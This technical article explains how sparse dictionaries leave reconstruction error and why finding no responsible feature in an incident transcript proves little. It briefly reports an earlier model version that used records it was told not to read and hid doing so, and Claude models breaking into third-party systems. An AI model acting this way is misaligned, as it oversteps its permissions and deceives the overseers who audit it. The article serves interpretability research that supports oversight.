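# Reconstruction error of sparse dictionaries on unusual inputs, and what it means when no responsible feature is found

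## How a sparse dictionary splits an activation into features and an error

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal state of a language model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that are hard for people to interpret directly. A sparse dictionary approximates each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers can often name what a feature represents, such as personal pronouns or malware. The sum never matches the original list exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error. This error matters most when someone wants to draw a conclusion from the absence of a feature.

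Safety teams use dictionaries to find out why a model misbehaved. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, staff typically come across a transcript with worrying behaviour, then look for the important features active in it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) estimated how much each feature contributed to a bad answer compared with a good answer to the same prompt, and kept the top hundred, typically from a dictionary of two million. Amplifying or suppressing many of those features raised or lowered the rate of bad behaviour.

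The incident input is all the text on which the deployed model misbehaved, including the system prompt, tool outputs and earlier turns. Sometimes an investigator runs the dictionary over it and finds no feature responsible for the misbehaviour. People do treat this null result as evidence. Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview has an example. An earlier version of the model, told not to read certain database records, wrote a search query that was too broad. The answer to its task appeared in the results, and the model used it and hid that it had. No concerning features were active while the model wrote the query, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the broad query was an accident.

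That inference has some support. Features for cheating and for possessing privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared, so the dictionary had relevant entries. But the inference holds only if the dictionary also captured whatever mattered on the tokens of the query itself, which a list of active features cannot establish.

(Dictionaries are not the only option. When Anthropic assessed four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems, its main interpretability tools were a method that produces written explanations of activations and another that compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. The company warned that the written explanations can be confabulated.)

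### From activation to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token also has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The *Gemma Scope* paper (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls the residual stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones. A single layer typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream.

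The most common sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds an activation from itself. It treats the activation of each token as a separate data point, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) spells out, and works in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The few nonzero results are the strengths of the active features. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds another constant vector. The sum x̂ is the rebuilt activation. There are far more directions than numbers in the activation. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope have between about 16,000 and a million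 directions.

A hypothetical example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the sentence "Sally threw the ball to me". On the token "me", an SAE might split the activation into one feature for personal pronouns, another for indirect objects and a third for playing sports. Nobody supplies these categories. They come out of training, which minimises a loss with two terms:

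L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared error. The second, S, is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic design in which S is the sum of the features' strengths. Lieberum and colleagues count the active features instead. A third design, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

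The loss leaves some error by design. If S counts active features, using one more feature on a token lowers the loss only when it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Training therefore favors leaving out any component of the activation smaller than that, even if the model's later layers depend on it heavily, because the standard loss has no term for the effect on later layers. However, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a few of the dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor collection for Gemma 3, with an extra term for the effect on the model's output.

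Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders are related to SAEs but have a different target. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. In Gemma Scope 2, that layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that processes each token on its own. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to study Anthropic's models.

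### The part outside the features

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the error of an SAE as the true activation minus the rebuilt one, e = x − x̂. Rearranging gives the identity on which everything else here rests:

x = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the feature directions. An activation equals a sum of features, plus a constant and the reconstruction error. For a transcoder, the error is the layer's true output minus the predicted output.

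The identity always holds exactly, because e is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. Even a dictionary of random directions would satisfy it, so the identity is no evidence that a dictionary is good. A feature search covers only the f's and d's. If the direction that drove the misbehaviour lies in e, no list of active features will contain it, even if the list is complete and the labels are accurate.

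Many experiments also keep the error in the model's computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent such analyses are, follows the common practice of inserting each SAE into the running model and adding its error e back. The procedure then sets one feature to zero, leaves e unchanged, and lets the model continue. Adding the error back keeps the model from running on an approximation, but it also means that anything in e reaches the later layers in full. Attribution graphs, which map what fed into one particular output, also include this error, as error nodes.

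### Measuring the error on one token

The simplest measure is the squared error, ‖e‖². But activations at different layers and sites can differ in size by orders of magnitude, as Lieberum and colleagues note, so the same squared error may be trivial at one site and severe at another. One remedy, used in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is to divide the length (norm) of the error by the length of the activation.

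More often, researchers report the fraction of variance unexplained, or unexplained share. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

unexplained share = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over tokens. Zero means a perfect rebuild. One means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the mean every time. For a single token, an investigator can drop both averages and take the ratio.

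An example with two invented tokens shows how much the choice of measure matters. If the mean activation is zero, the unexplained share is the squared error divided by the squared norm.

| | Norm of activation | Norm of error | Squared error | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 10 | 3 | 9 | 9% |
| Token B | 100 | 20 | 400 | 4% |

B's squared error is more than forty times A's, but A has the larger unexplained share. The unexplained share is usually more useful to an investigator, because models such as Gemma 2 rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, and this shrinks a large error on a very large vector along with the vector.

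But pooling the two tokens brings the problem back. The formula above divides the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared norms, which gives 409/10,100, or about 4.0%, almost the same as B's share alone. If the dictionary reconstructed none of token A, the pooled share would rise only to about 5.0%.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar case in SAEs for vision models, where some image tokens have unusually large norms. In CLIP-B/16, the unexplained share was 2.1% on those outlier tokens and 9.9% on all tokens together. Evaluating the dictionary mainly on the largest activations would therefore have made its error look several times smaller than it was.

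Cosine similarity measures the angle between the true and the rebuilt activation, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If the error is at right angles to the rebuilt vector, token A scores 0.954 and token B 0.980, which both look excellent. The measure also ignores length, so a rebuilt vector that points in the right direction but has half the correct length still scores 1.

All these figures compare vectors. To find out whether the error affects the model's output, researchers replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with the original. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, and the increase in this loss measures how much the substitution worsens the prediction. KL divergence compares the full probability distributions over next tokens with and without the substitution, so it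 also detects changes in the probabilities of tokens that did not appear.

Papers often rescale both against the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. Karvonen and colleagues use

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* the loss with the rebuilt activation and H₀ the loss with zeros. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) has the equivalent for KL divergence. Zeros are a very low bar. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0 and the loss with the rebuilt activation is 2.2. The score is 98%, yet the model now gives the right token, in a typical case, about 18% less probability than before.

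The vector measures and the output measures can also disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same unexplained share whether they rebuilt the residual stream or the output of a single sublayer, but the loss rose consistently more for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is a bottleneck, so an error there affects everything downstream. For an incident, the most useful version of the test is to substitute the rebuilt activation at the token where the model committed to the harmful action and see whether the action is still likely.

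### Why a good average does not settle a single case

The quality figures published with a dictionary are almost always averages. For both Gemma Scope collections, they are averages over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens in all, from the same distribution as the training data. The averages exclude special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a sequence.

Averages are useful here because training minimises an average, so an average shows whether training worked. They are also stable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares how much scores differ between dictionaries with how much they vary from one training checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error and explained variance, and 4.2 for a standard test of whether single features match known concepts. Averages are probably the best place to start when choosing between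 two dictionaries. Even for that purpose, Karvonen and colleagues regard the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, since an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory rebuild everything perfectly with one feature at a time and explain nothing.

An investigator instead starts with an existing dictionary and asks about one input, which may look nothing like the test text. Training samples can be narrow. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used SAEs trained on only the first 128 tokens of random documents, while an incident transcript may run to many thousands of tokens, much of it machine output. McDougall and colleagues narrowed the gap for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by fine-tuning dictionaries on chat data, but their evaluations use pretraining text unless otherwise noted. *At the Edge of Understanding* points out that inputs unlike the training data often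 have a larger reconstruction error.

Even an average over the incident input itself can mislead. Suppose a transcript has a thousand tokens, all with activations of the same size. The dictionary misses 10% of the activation on 997 of them and 90% on the three where the model selects the harmful action. The average error is 10.24%, barely above the error on the other 997 tokens. Common percentiles can miss the problem too. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles beside the mean, which is better practice than most, but three tokens in a thousand are too few to affect the 90th. Of these statistics, only the maximum, which the same paper tracks for some measures, would reveal them.

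Delisle and Tan found a related failure that needs no unusual text at all. In many models a few enormous values, the "massive activations" of their title, put nearly all the variance along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the overall figure splits into two parts:

total unexplained share = w × (share missed along that direction) + (1 − w) × (share missed everywhere else)

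In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999, meaning that one direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so errors in the other directions barely affect the total variance explained. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance in the other directions.

Not every dictionary has this problem. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically within 5% of the headline figure for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but about twice the headline figure for Gemma Scope 2 and nearly a hundred times for Qwen Scope. In Qwen Scope the gap almost disappeared when Delisle and Tan removed the activations with extreme norms. These made up about 0.8% of the total at the layers they tested, but had largely determined the published-style score.

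The error is easy to check for a particular incident. Once the dictionary has run, the investigator can subtract x̂ from x for each token and compare the result with the errors on ordinary text at the same layer, after removing any dominant direction. If the unexplained share is 15% on ordinary tokens but 60% on the tokens where the model went wrong, a null result on the latter deserves little weight. If it is 15% on both, the dictionary was at least working normally, but the search still could not have found anything in the unexplained 15% of the activation's variation.

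## What the error consists of

How much the unexplained 15% matters depends on what is in it. Some of it may be a concept that drove the misbehaviour. Some may be a distortion that the dictionary produced and that was never in the model's activations. Engels and colleagues propose a simple model for separating these possibilities. They suppose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part, meaning structure that spreads over so many directions at once that no short list of features can describe it. If the dictionary has learned only the most common features, its error has three terms:

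e = features it did not learn + dense part + introduced error

The introduced error is the gap between what the learned features contribute to the activation and what the dictionary computes for them. It can come from the encoder, which may give a feature the wrong strength, or from the decoder, whose directions may be slightly off. We can't separate the three terms by inspecting an error vector, but their sizes matter because each would affect a failed search differently.

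### Concepts the dictionary never learned

An unlearned concept can cause behaviour like any other, even though no feature stands for it.

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary, because training minimises the average error over tokens. In a test described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained dictionaries with 3,200 features, enough for one per direction. When a few directions were common and most were rare, two standard dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The directions were random and independent, unlike real concepts, so the percentages do not carry over to a language model. Still, a dictionary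 can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing almost every rare concept.

This is a problem for incident work, where the important concept may be rare in ordinary text. It is also the main argument for training dictionaries on a narrower domain.

### Structure too dense for a short list

A stylised model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) helps to explain how a sparse code can lose dense structure. An activation during reasoning has one stable direction v₁, plus random variation g that spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions:

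h = a v₁ + b g

The variation has total size b, but its typical size along any single direction is only b/√(k − 1). Suppose that a and b are both 10 and that there are 100 directions of variation. The variation is then as large as the stable part overall, but typically only about 1 along any one direction. A dictionary that sets every strength below 3 to zero will keep the stable direction and drop nearly everything else. The investigator sees a clear feature for reasoning, but about half of the activation's squared length is in the error, including nearly everything that distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another.

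Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give the best evidence that real dense structure can do something useful. They studied features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, which might have been by-products of training. They removed these features' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned almost no dense features, so the density was a property of the model.

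Some of these features tracked the position of a token in its sentence or context. Removing one pair changed how uncertain the model was about the next token. The most interesting pairs seemed to track whichever idea was active in the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from press conferences in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed activations along such directions, the model's continuations moved towards the idea the direction represented in that passage. For the pairs with the clearest effects, a judge model labelled 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same passage, and 53–80% when given examples from other passages.

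A direction like this could easily matter in an incident, and a fixed label would describe it badly. The study supports the view that dense structure can influence behaviour. But the dictionary had captured these particular signals, typically by using two opposed features for one direction, so the study is much weaker evidence about the dense structure that dictionaries leave out.

Curved structure is a related problem. According to Shi and colleagues, some models keep a running character count along a curve in activation space, which a dictionary can only approximate with many local features. Adding features makes the approximation finer, so curvature alone does not prove that some error must remain.

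### Errors of the dictionary's own making

Sometimes the dictionary has the right direction but the encoder fails to activate it. The concept's contribution then stays in the error, and it could well be the cause of the behaviour. This is the easiest case to repair, because a better encoder can activate the feature without any retraining. Engels and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B by keeping the dictionary's directions and using a greedy search called gradient pursuit to choose better strengths, with the same number of active features. The total unexplained share fell by only 3–5%, so mistakes that this search can fix seem to be a small part of the error, at least on ordinary text.

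Shrinkage is a more systematic encoder error. It occurs in dictionaries whose penalty is the sum of the strengths, and Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out the ideal case. Suppose an activation lies at distance r from the decoder's constant vector, and the dictionary happens to have a feature pointing exactly at it. With strength a and penalty 2λa, the loss is

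(r − a)² + 2λa

which is lowest at a = r − λ. So the best possible strength is always too low by λ, and even a dictionary with a separate feature for every activation would leave an error of length λ. Shrinkage rarely hides a cause, since the feature stays on the list with a reduced strength. The exception is an activation within λ of the constant vector, for which the best strength is zero.

The dictionary can also add a component s to the rebuilt activation that the true activation lacks. The error then contains −s, and the two cancel when the error is added back. The model ran on the true activation, so neither s nor −s can have caused the incident. But s can make experiments misleading, because if a researcher inserts the rebuilt activation without its error, the model runs on s.

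Some of the error also comes from the training method. Delisle and Tan retrained dictionaries on activations with the dominant direction removed, then added it back after reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the other directions by 33.9% with the same number of active features, so about a third of that error was not due to the activations being hard to describe sparsely. In the other models tested, the error fell by only 0.8–4.9%.

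Finally, the feature an investigator expects can be inactive even when there is no reconstruction error. Suppose one concept appears only alongside a broader one, as "short" does with "begins with S". The dictionary can store both directions in the feature for "short" and leave the broader feature inactive. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity penalty is lower because one feature is active instead of two. Shi and colleagues describe this happening with "short" in Gemma 2 2B.

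### How predictable the error is

Engels and colleagues tested their account on 329 dictionaries from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, which cover Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit the predictions and the rest to test them.

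The first experiment used a linear probe (an ordinary linear regression) to predict the squared norm of the error from the activation. The probe explained 70–95% of the variance, with the weakest results in the first and last few layers. This is surprisingly high, because the norm seems to depend on every mistake in the reconstruction.

The proposed explanation assumes that the error is a sum of unlearned features at right angles to each other, and that feature i is either off or on with a fixed strength sᵢ. Adding up all their directions yᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, gives the probe a = Σ sᵢyᵢ. The dot product of a with the activation is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active unlearned features, which equals the squared norm of the error. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is imperfect in practice, but the result is what we would expect if much of the error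 consisted of recurring directions that the dictionary had not learned.

The second experiment tried to predict the whole error vector with a linear map. This was harder, and the maps explained 15–72% of the variance, with lower values for dictionaries that had more features or more active features. The maps did more than correct the length of Gemma Scope's rebuilt activations, which are about 10% too short. If they had only corrected the length, their predictions would have pointed almost exactly along the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

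Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear and the remainder nonlinear. They suspect that the linear part is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and that the nonlinear part is mostly error the dictionary introduces. They reason that a linear map can recover directions the dictionary ignores, but cannot easily reproduce distortions from an encoder that sets most feature strengths to zero.

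To check this, they treated a dictionary's own output as if it were a real activation, so that they knew the true features. They added noise to the input to simulate dense structure, and to the output to introduce error. Their estimates of dense structure and error correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method did not work as expected when they used random directions instead of learned ones.

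They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error of one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, which were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained. The difference is in the expected direction but small. The nonlinear part probably contains some real structure as well as distortion, since it would be surprising for a sparse dictionary to explain 41% of pure distortion.

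Shi and colleagues caution that the 15–72% figure is an average over the coordinates of the error vector, so a coordinate that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. The figure is therefore not the share of the total error that a linear map can predict. They also caution that calling error "nonlinear" means only that one linear map failed to predict it, which does not show that the underlying features are nonlinear.

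Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's output. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with its rebuilt version, added back one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost cross-entropy this recovered. Each part recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest, the linear part perhaps slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore shouldn't be dismissed as harmless noise, but this test cannot establish that the model originally relied on it, because adding it back also cancels any spurious material in the rebuilt activation.

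### Why a bigger dictionary may not help

Using a larger dictionary may not fix a badly reconstructed input. Engels and colleagues compared Gemma 2 9B dictionaries of different sizes, with about 60 active features each, and found that the larger ones mostly had high error on the same tokens as the smaller ones. They could predict the large dictionary's squared error fairly well by multiplying the small one's by a constant, though less well as the gap in size grew.

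The split offers a reason. As the dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error hardly changed, either on average or on individual tokens. Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted at layer 20, where n is the number of features:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This gives an error of about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. A further 64-fold increase in features would reduce the error to about 19.5%, and no increase would reduce it below 18.6%. That floor is extrapolated well beyond the largest dictionary in the collection, so it may not hold. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionary size increased.

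Larger dictionaries learn new features. A survey by Shi and colleagues describes an experiment in which adding a large dictionary's features that a smaller dictionary lacked to the smaller one reduced its squared error by about 10%. A larger dictionary might therefore find the missing cause if it is an unlearned concept, but will probably help little if it is dense structure. In a control by Gao and colleagues, also covered in the survey, the error on pure Gaussian noise barely fell as dictionaries grew, while the error on GPT-2 activations fell much faster.

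If a search finds no responsible feature, a second empty result from a wider dictionary of the same kind adds little evidence, because the two results are far from independent. Allowing more active features may be more useful, since that also reduced the nonlinear error. These findings come from ordinary text, and we don't know whether they hold on incident inputs, where a dictionary's training data may matter more than its size.

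A linear probe can predict most of the variation in squared error from the activation. So if the error jumps on the tokens where the model went wrong, the jump may only mean that these tokens belong to a type of text that this dictionary always handles badly, not that something hidden and important happened there. In Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error much better than the activation's norm, the token's identity or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did best. The predictability is therefore not just a result of large activations having large errors.

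One sensible check is to fit the probe on ordinary text and test whether the error on the incident tokens is higher than the probe predicts. If it isn't, that would remove the suspicion that the error is unusual, but the blind spot would remain because the dictionary still failed to reconstruct the activations on those tokens.

### What an optimal dictionary leaves out

Unlike Engels and colleagues, who start from an assumption about activations, Dorrell starts from the training loss and asks which patterns could remain in a dictionary's error if the dictionary minimised that loss.

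Take a pattern in the error with direction u. Let s be its strength on each token, measured from its average, and σ² its variance. Now take any feature in the dictionary, and let θ be the angle between its direction and u. If the feature also responded to the pattern, the error would change by an amount that depends on σ² cos θ. But strengths cannot be negative, so the change may require raising the feature's strength on every token, and the penalty makes that expensive. The pattern can stay in the error only if

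−σ² cos θ lies between λ × min(s) and λ × max(s)

where the minimum and maximum cover only the tokens on which the feature is off. A heavier penalty λ widens the range and lets more patterns remain.

A pattern can remain in the error if it varies widely while each feature is off, because no existing feature is then a good substitute for it. This rules out a pattern that appears only when some feature is on. Dorrell's example is a dictionary with a feature for dogs and none for labradors. While the dog feature is off, the labrador pattern never varies, so the allowed range shrinks to a single point, and the optimal dictionary has to merge the labrador direction into the dog feature.

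If this carries over to incidents, the features should at least partly represent a special case of a concept in the dictionary. A search might find "deception" but not the detail that the target was an auditor. A concept that occurs independently of everything in the dictionary could remain entirely in the error.

The same condition can show when a dictionary no longer suits a text. Dorrell calculated the smallest penalty at which the observed error would be acceptable and divided it by the penalty used in training. A ratio above 1 means the dictionary is leaving out something it should have captured if it had been trained on that text. The dictionaries were for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

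| Text | Ratio |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText, C4 (another web collection), and English, German and French Wikipedia | 0.19–0.35 |
| The Pile | 0.45–0.81 |
| Code | 1.0–1.9 |

The condition failed only on code. The clearest violations were in the smallest dictionary, where 18 of 768 features broke it. In the main dictionary, four of 24,576 features did, by no more than 5%. All of these features aligned with the largest pattern in the error, which ran from indentation spaces to fragments of variable names. On code, 60–100% of their activity was on whitespace, whereas on web text most of them had responded to formatting and to fragments of characters such as curly quotation marks. A feature label derived from web text could therefore mislead an investigator reading a code transcript, even if the dictionary is missing nothing.

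Passing the test is much less informative than failing it, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary. When Dorrell applied the main dictionary to layer 4, which it was not meant for, it left 77% of the variance unexplained and still passed with a ratio of 0.78. The theory also assumes a perfect encoder and a penalty on the sum of strengths, and many recent dictionaries do not use that penalty.

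### Different meanings of "unexplained"

Published figures for how much of a model is explained can't be converted into one another, so these sources of error can't be added up to give the fraction that remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues warn that such figures measure different things. One report on Claude 3 Sonnet gives at least 65% of activation variance explained. Another, on an 18-layer model, implies that 39% of the influence in its attribution graphs, measured as a share of weighted paths, passes through error nodes. A third reports that such graphs gave satisfying insight, in its authors' own judgment, on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

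A component's share of variance, even when measured perfectly, is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. One dictionary described in the survey devoted 593 features to a high-variance direction that had no effect on the output after the first token. Small components can also have large effects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) isolated a part of certain concept vectors according to how strongly it influenced which words the model would produce. That part held only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

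A component that size would fit easily within the error of most dictionaries, but the experiment did not test how well a dictionary reconstructs it, so we don't know whether it ends up there.

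## Measured error on chat templates, tool outputs, code and long contexts

Most of the experiments so far used web pages and similar documents. An incident transcript can also contain chat markers, tool descriptions, code and machine output, and it can be very long. The unexplained share usually rises on chat text, and some dictionaries fail completely on a small number of tokens with enormous norms. Late positions do not seem to be a problem in themselves. There is almost no direct evidence about tool outputs.

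Any rise in error on unusual inputs should be compared with the error on ordinary text. Delisle and Tan ran 44 released dictionaries on Wikipedia articles. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction ranged from 11% to 44%, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary. A rise of five percentage points on chat text is therefore small compared with the differences between dictionaries already in use.

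### Chat text

Companies make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to continue documents. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train one on the base model and reuse it on the chat model. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, used a dictionary trained on the base version of GPT-4o with pretraining documents, then applied it to conversations with fine-tuned versions. Both the text and the model's weights differed from those used to train the dictionary.

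Early tests in 2024 measured the two changes separately in Mistral-7B. The researchers trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, using Pile documents for both. They then ran both dictionaries on the Pile and on about 50 instructions with the chat model's replies. The figures below are unexplained shares and exclude tokens with extreme norms.

| Model and text | Base dictionary | Chat dictionary |
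|---|---|---|
| Base model, Pile | 31.9% | 47.4% |
| Chat model, Pile | 39.1% | 30.8% |
| Chat model, user prompts | 47.7% | 37.4% |
| Chat model, its own replies | 50.3% | 45.6% |

Changing the model added about 7 points to the base dictionary's error, and changing the text added another 9 to 11. The chat dictionary also did much worse on chat text than on the Pile, even though it was trained on the chat model. So the kind of text mattered at least as much as the fine-tuning. A shortage of active features does not explain the rise in the base dictionary's error, because it used 190 features per token on the replies, compared with 95 on the base model.

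These tests have a reputation for showing that dictionaries transfer well, mainly because of the percentage of loss recovered. On the replies, the base dictionary recovered 97.4%, almost the same as the chat dictionary's 97.7%. Both percentages are high because they are measured against replacing the activations with zeros, which raises the loss far more than either dictionary does. The base dictionary still raised the loss on the replies from 0.16 to 0.49, so the model typically gave the actual next token about 28% less probability. On the Pile, the same dictionary raised the chat model's loss by only 0.10.

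A dictionary trained on a base model can also fail outright on the chat model. For the first-generation Gemma 2B, the dictionary's squared error on the chat model was about 16 times the variance of the activations, far worse than always predicting the mean. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries with 65,536 features on each base model, using two billion tokens of general text, and tested them at three depths. Moving from general text to real chat conversations raised the unexplained share by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The error hardly changed in Qwen2.5, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in that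 family's base training.

It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. If a dictionary misses 20% of the variance on general text, a total rise of 7–8% would bring the missed share to 27–28% on the first reading or about 21.5% on the second. Either way, the rise is smaller than in the early Mistral test, but the text again contributes more than the fine-tuning.

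Galichin and colleagues also ran the base and chat models on the same text and kept the tokens where fine-tuning had changed the activation most, defined as those where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were typically 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. They reasonably take this as evidence that the dictionary captures patterns specific to the chat model. But an error of that size could also contain a good part of what fine-tuning changed, which matters if an investigator suspects that fine-tuning caused the misbehaviour.

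Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and used them to compare dictionaries trained on the base and chat models. The two dictionaries increased the loss by almost the same amount, but they differed more in the share of variance they left unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and also adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. A base dictionary could miss these new features without raising the loss much.

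If that is right, a small increase in loss is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured everything relevant in a chat model. A new feature might barely affect most replies and still determine what the model does in a rare situation. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports high loss recovery for its dictionaries, both on a mix of data that included chat and on Wikipedia text. This shows that the dictionaries preserve most of the model's ordinary predictions, but they could still miss such a feature.

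### Template tokens and extreme norms

A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's turns and the model's turns. These tokens have little meaning of their own, but the model can use them to store information about the conversation. Galichin and colleagues studied refusals using activations from the last template token before the reply. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the last token of the prompt to predict whether a model would use a tool. An investigator may well want to search for features at this point.

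The average error on chat text barely reflects the error on template tokens. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, ten of them template markers, and all the activations have the same size. If the dictionary misses 20% of every ordinary token, the average error is 19.6% when it reconstructs the markers perfectly and 21.6% when it misses them completely. That two-percentage-point difference would be easy to overlook among the other changes between web text and chat.

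In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at the last template token, then approximated it with the directions of 64 features from a base dictionary. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original. But when they removed the approximate direction from the model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the original direction. So the dictionary contained enough of the relevant information to control refusal, even though the features left about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained.

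Template tokens are a concern mainly because their activations can have very large norms. In the early transfer tests, dictionaries failed on a few tokens with extremely large activations. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, these made up about 0.2% of tokens and were nearly all beginning-of-sequence tokens or newlines. Including them raised the base dictionary's unexplained share on the Pile from 39% to 68% for Mistral, and from 41% to 260% for the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B. A small amount of further training fixed the problem, reducing the share to 35% for Mistral after 5 million activations and to 26% for Qwen after 2.5 million.

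Delisle and Tan tested the cause more cleanly by training dictionaries with and without the extreme activations and comparing the results on the same text.

| Model | Training data | Unexplained share, ordinary tokens | Unexplained share, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All tokens | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2 | Extreme norms removed | 9.3% | 353% |
| Gemma 2 2B | All tokens | 17.4% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Extreme norms removed | 17.2% | 644% |

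Removing the extreme activations from training barely changed reconstruction error on ordinary tokens but greatly increased it on the extreme tokens. Dictionaries trained on all tokens reconstructed the extreme ones well, so the failure was apparently due to the lack of similar examples in training.

Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat template. They excluded the markers that open the user's turn, because the activations there have much larger norms and are identical in every document, but kept the markers that open the model's reply. These dictionaries should therefore have higher error on the opening user markers than on the reply markers, although Lieberum and colleagues don't report separate errors for either.

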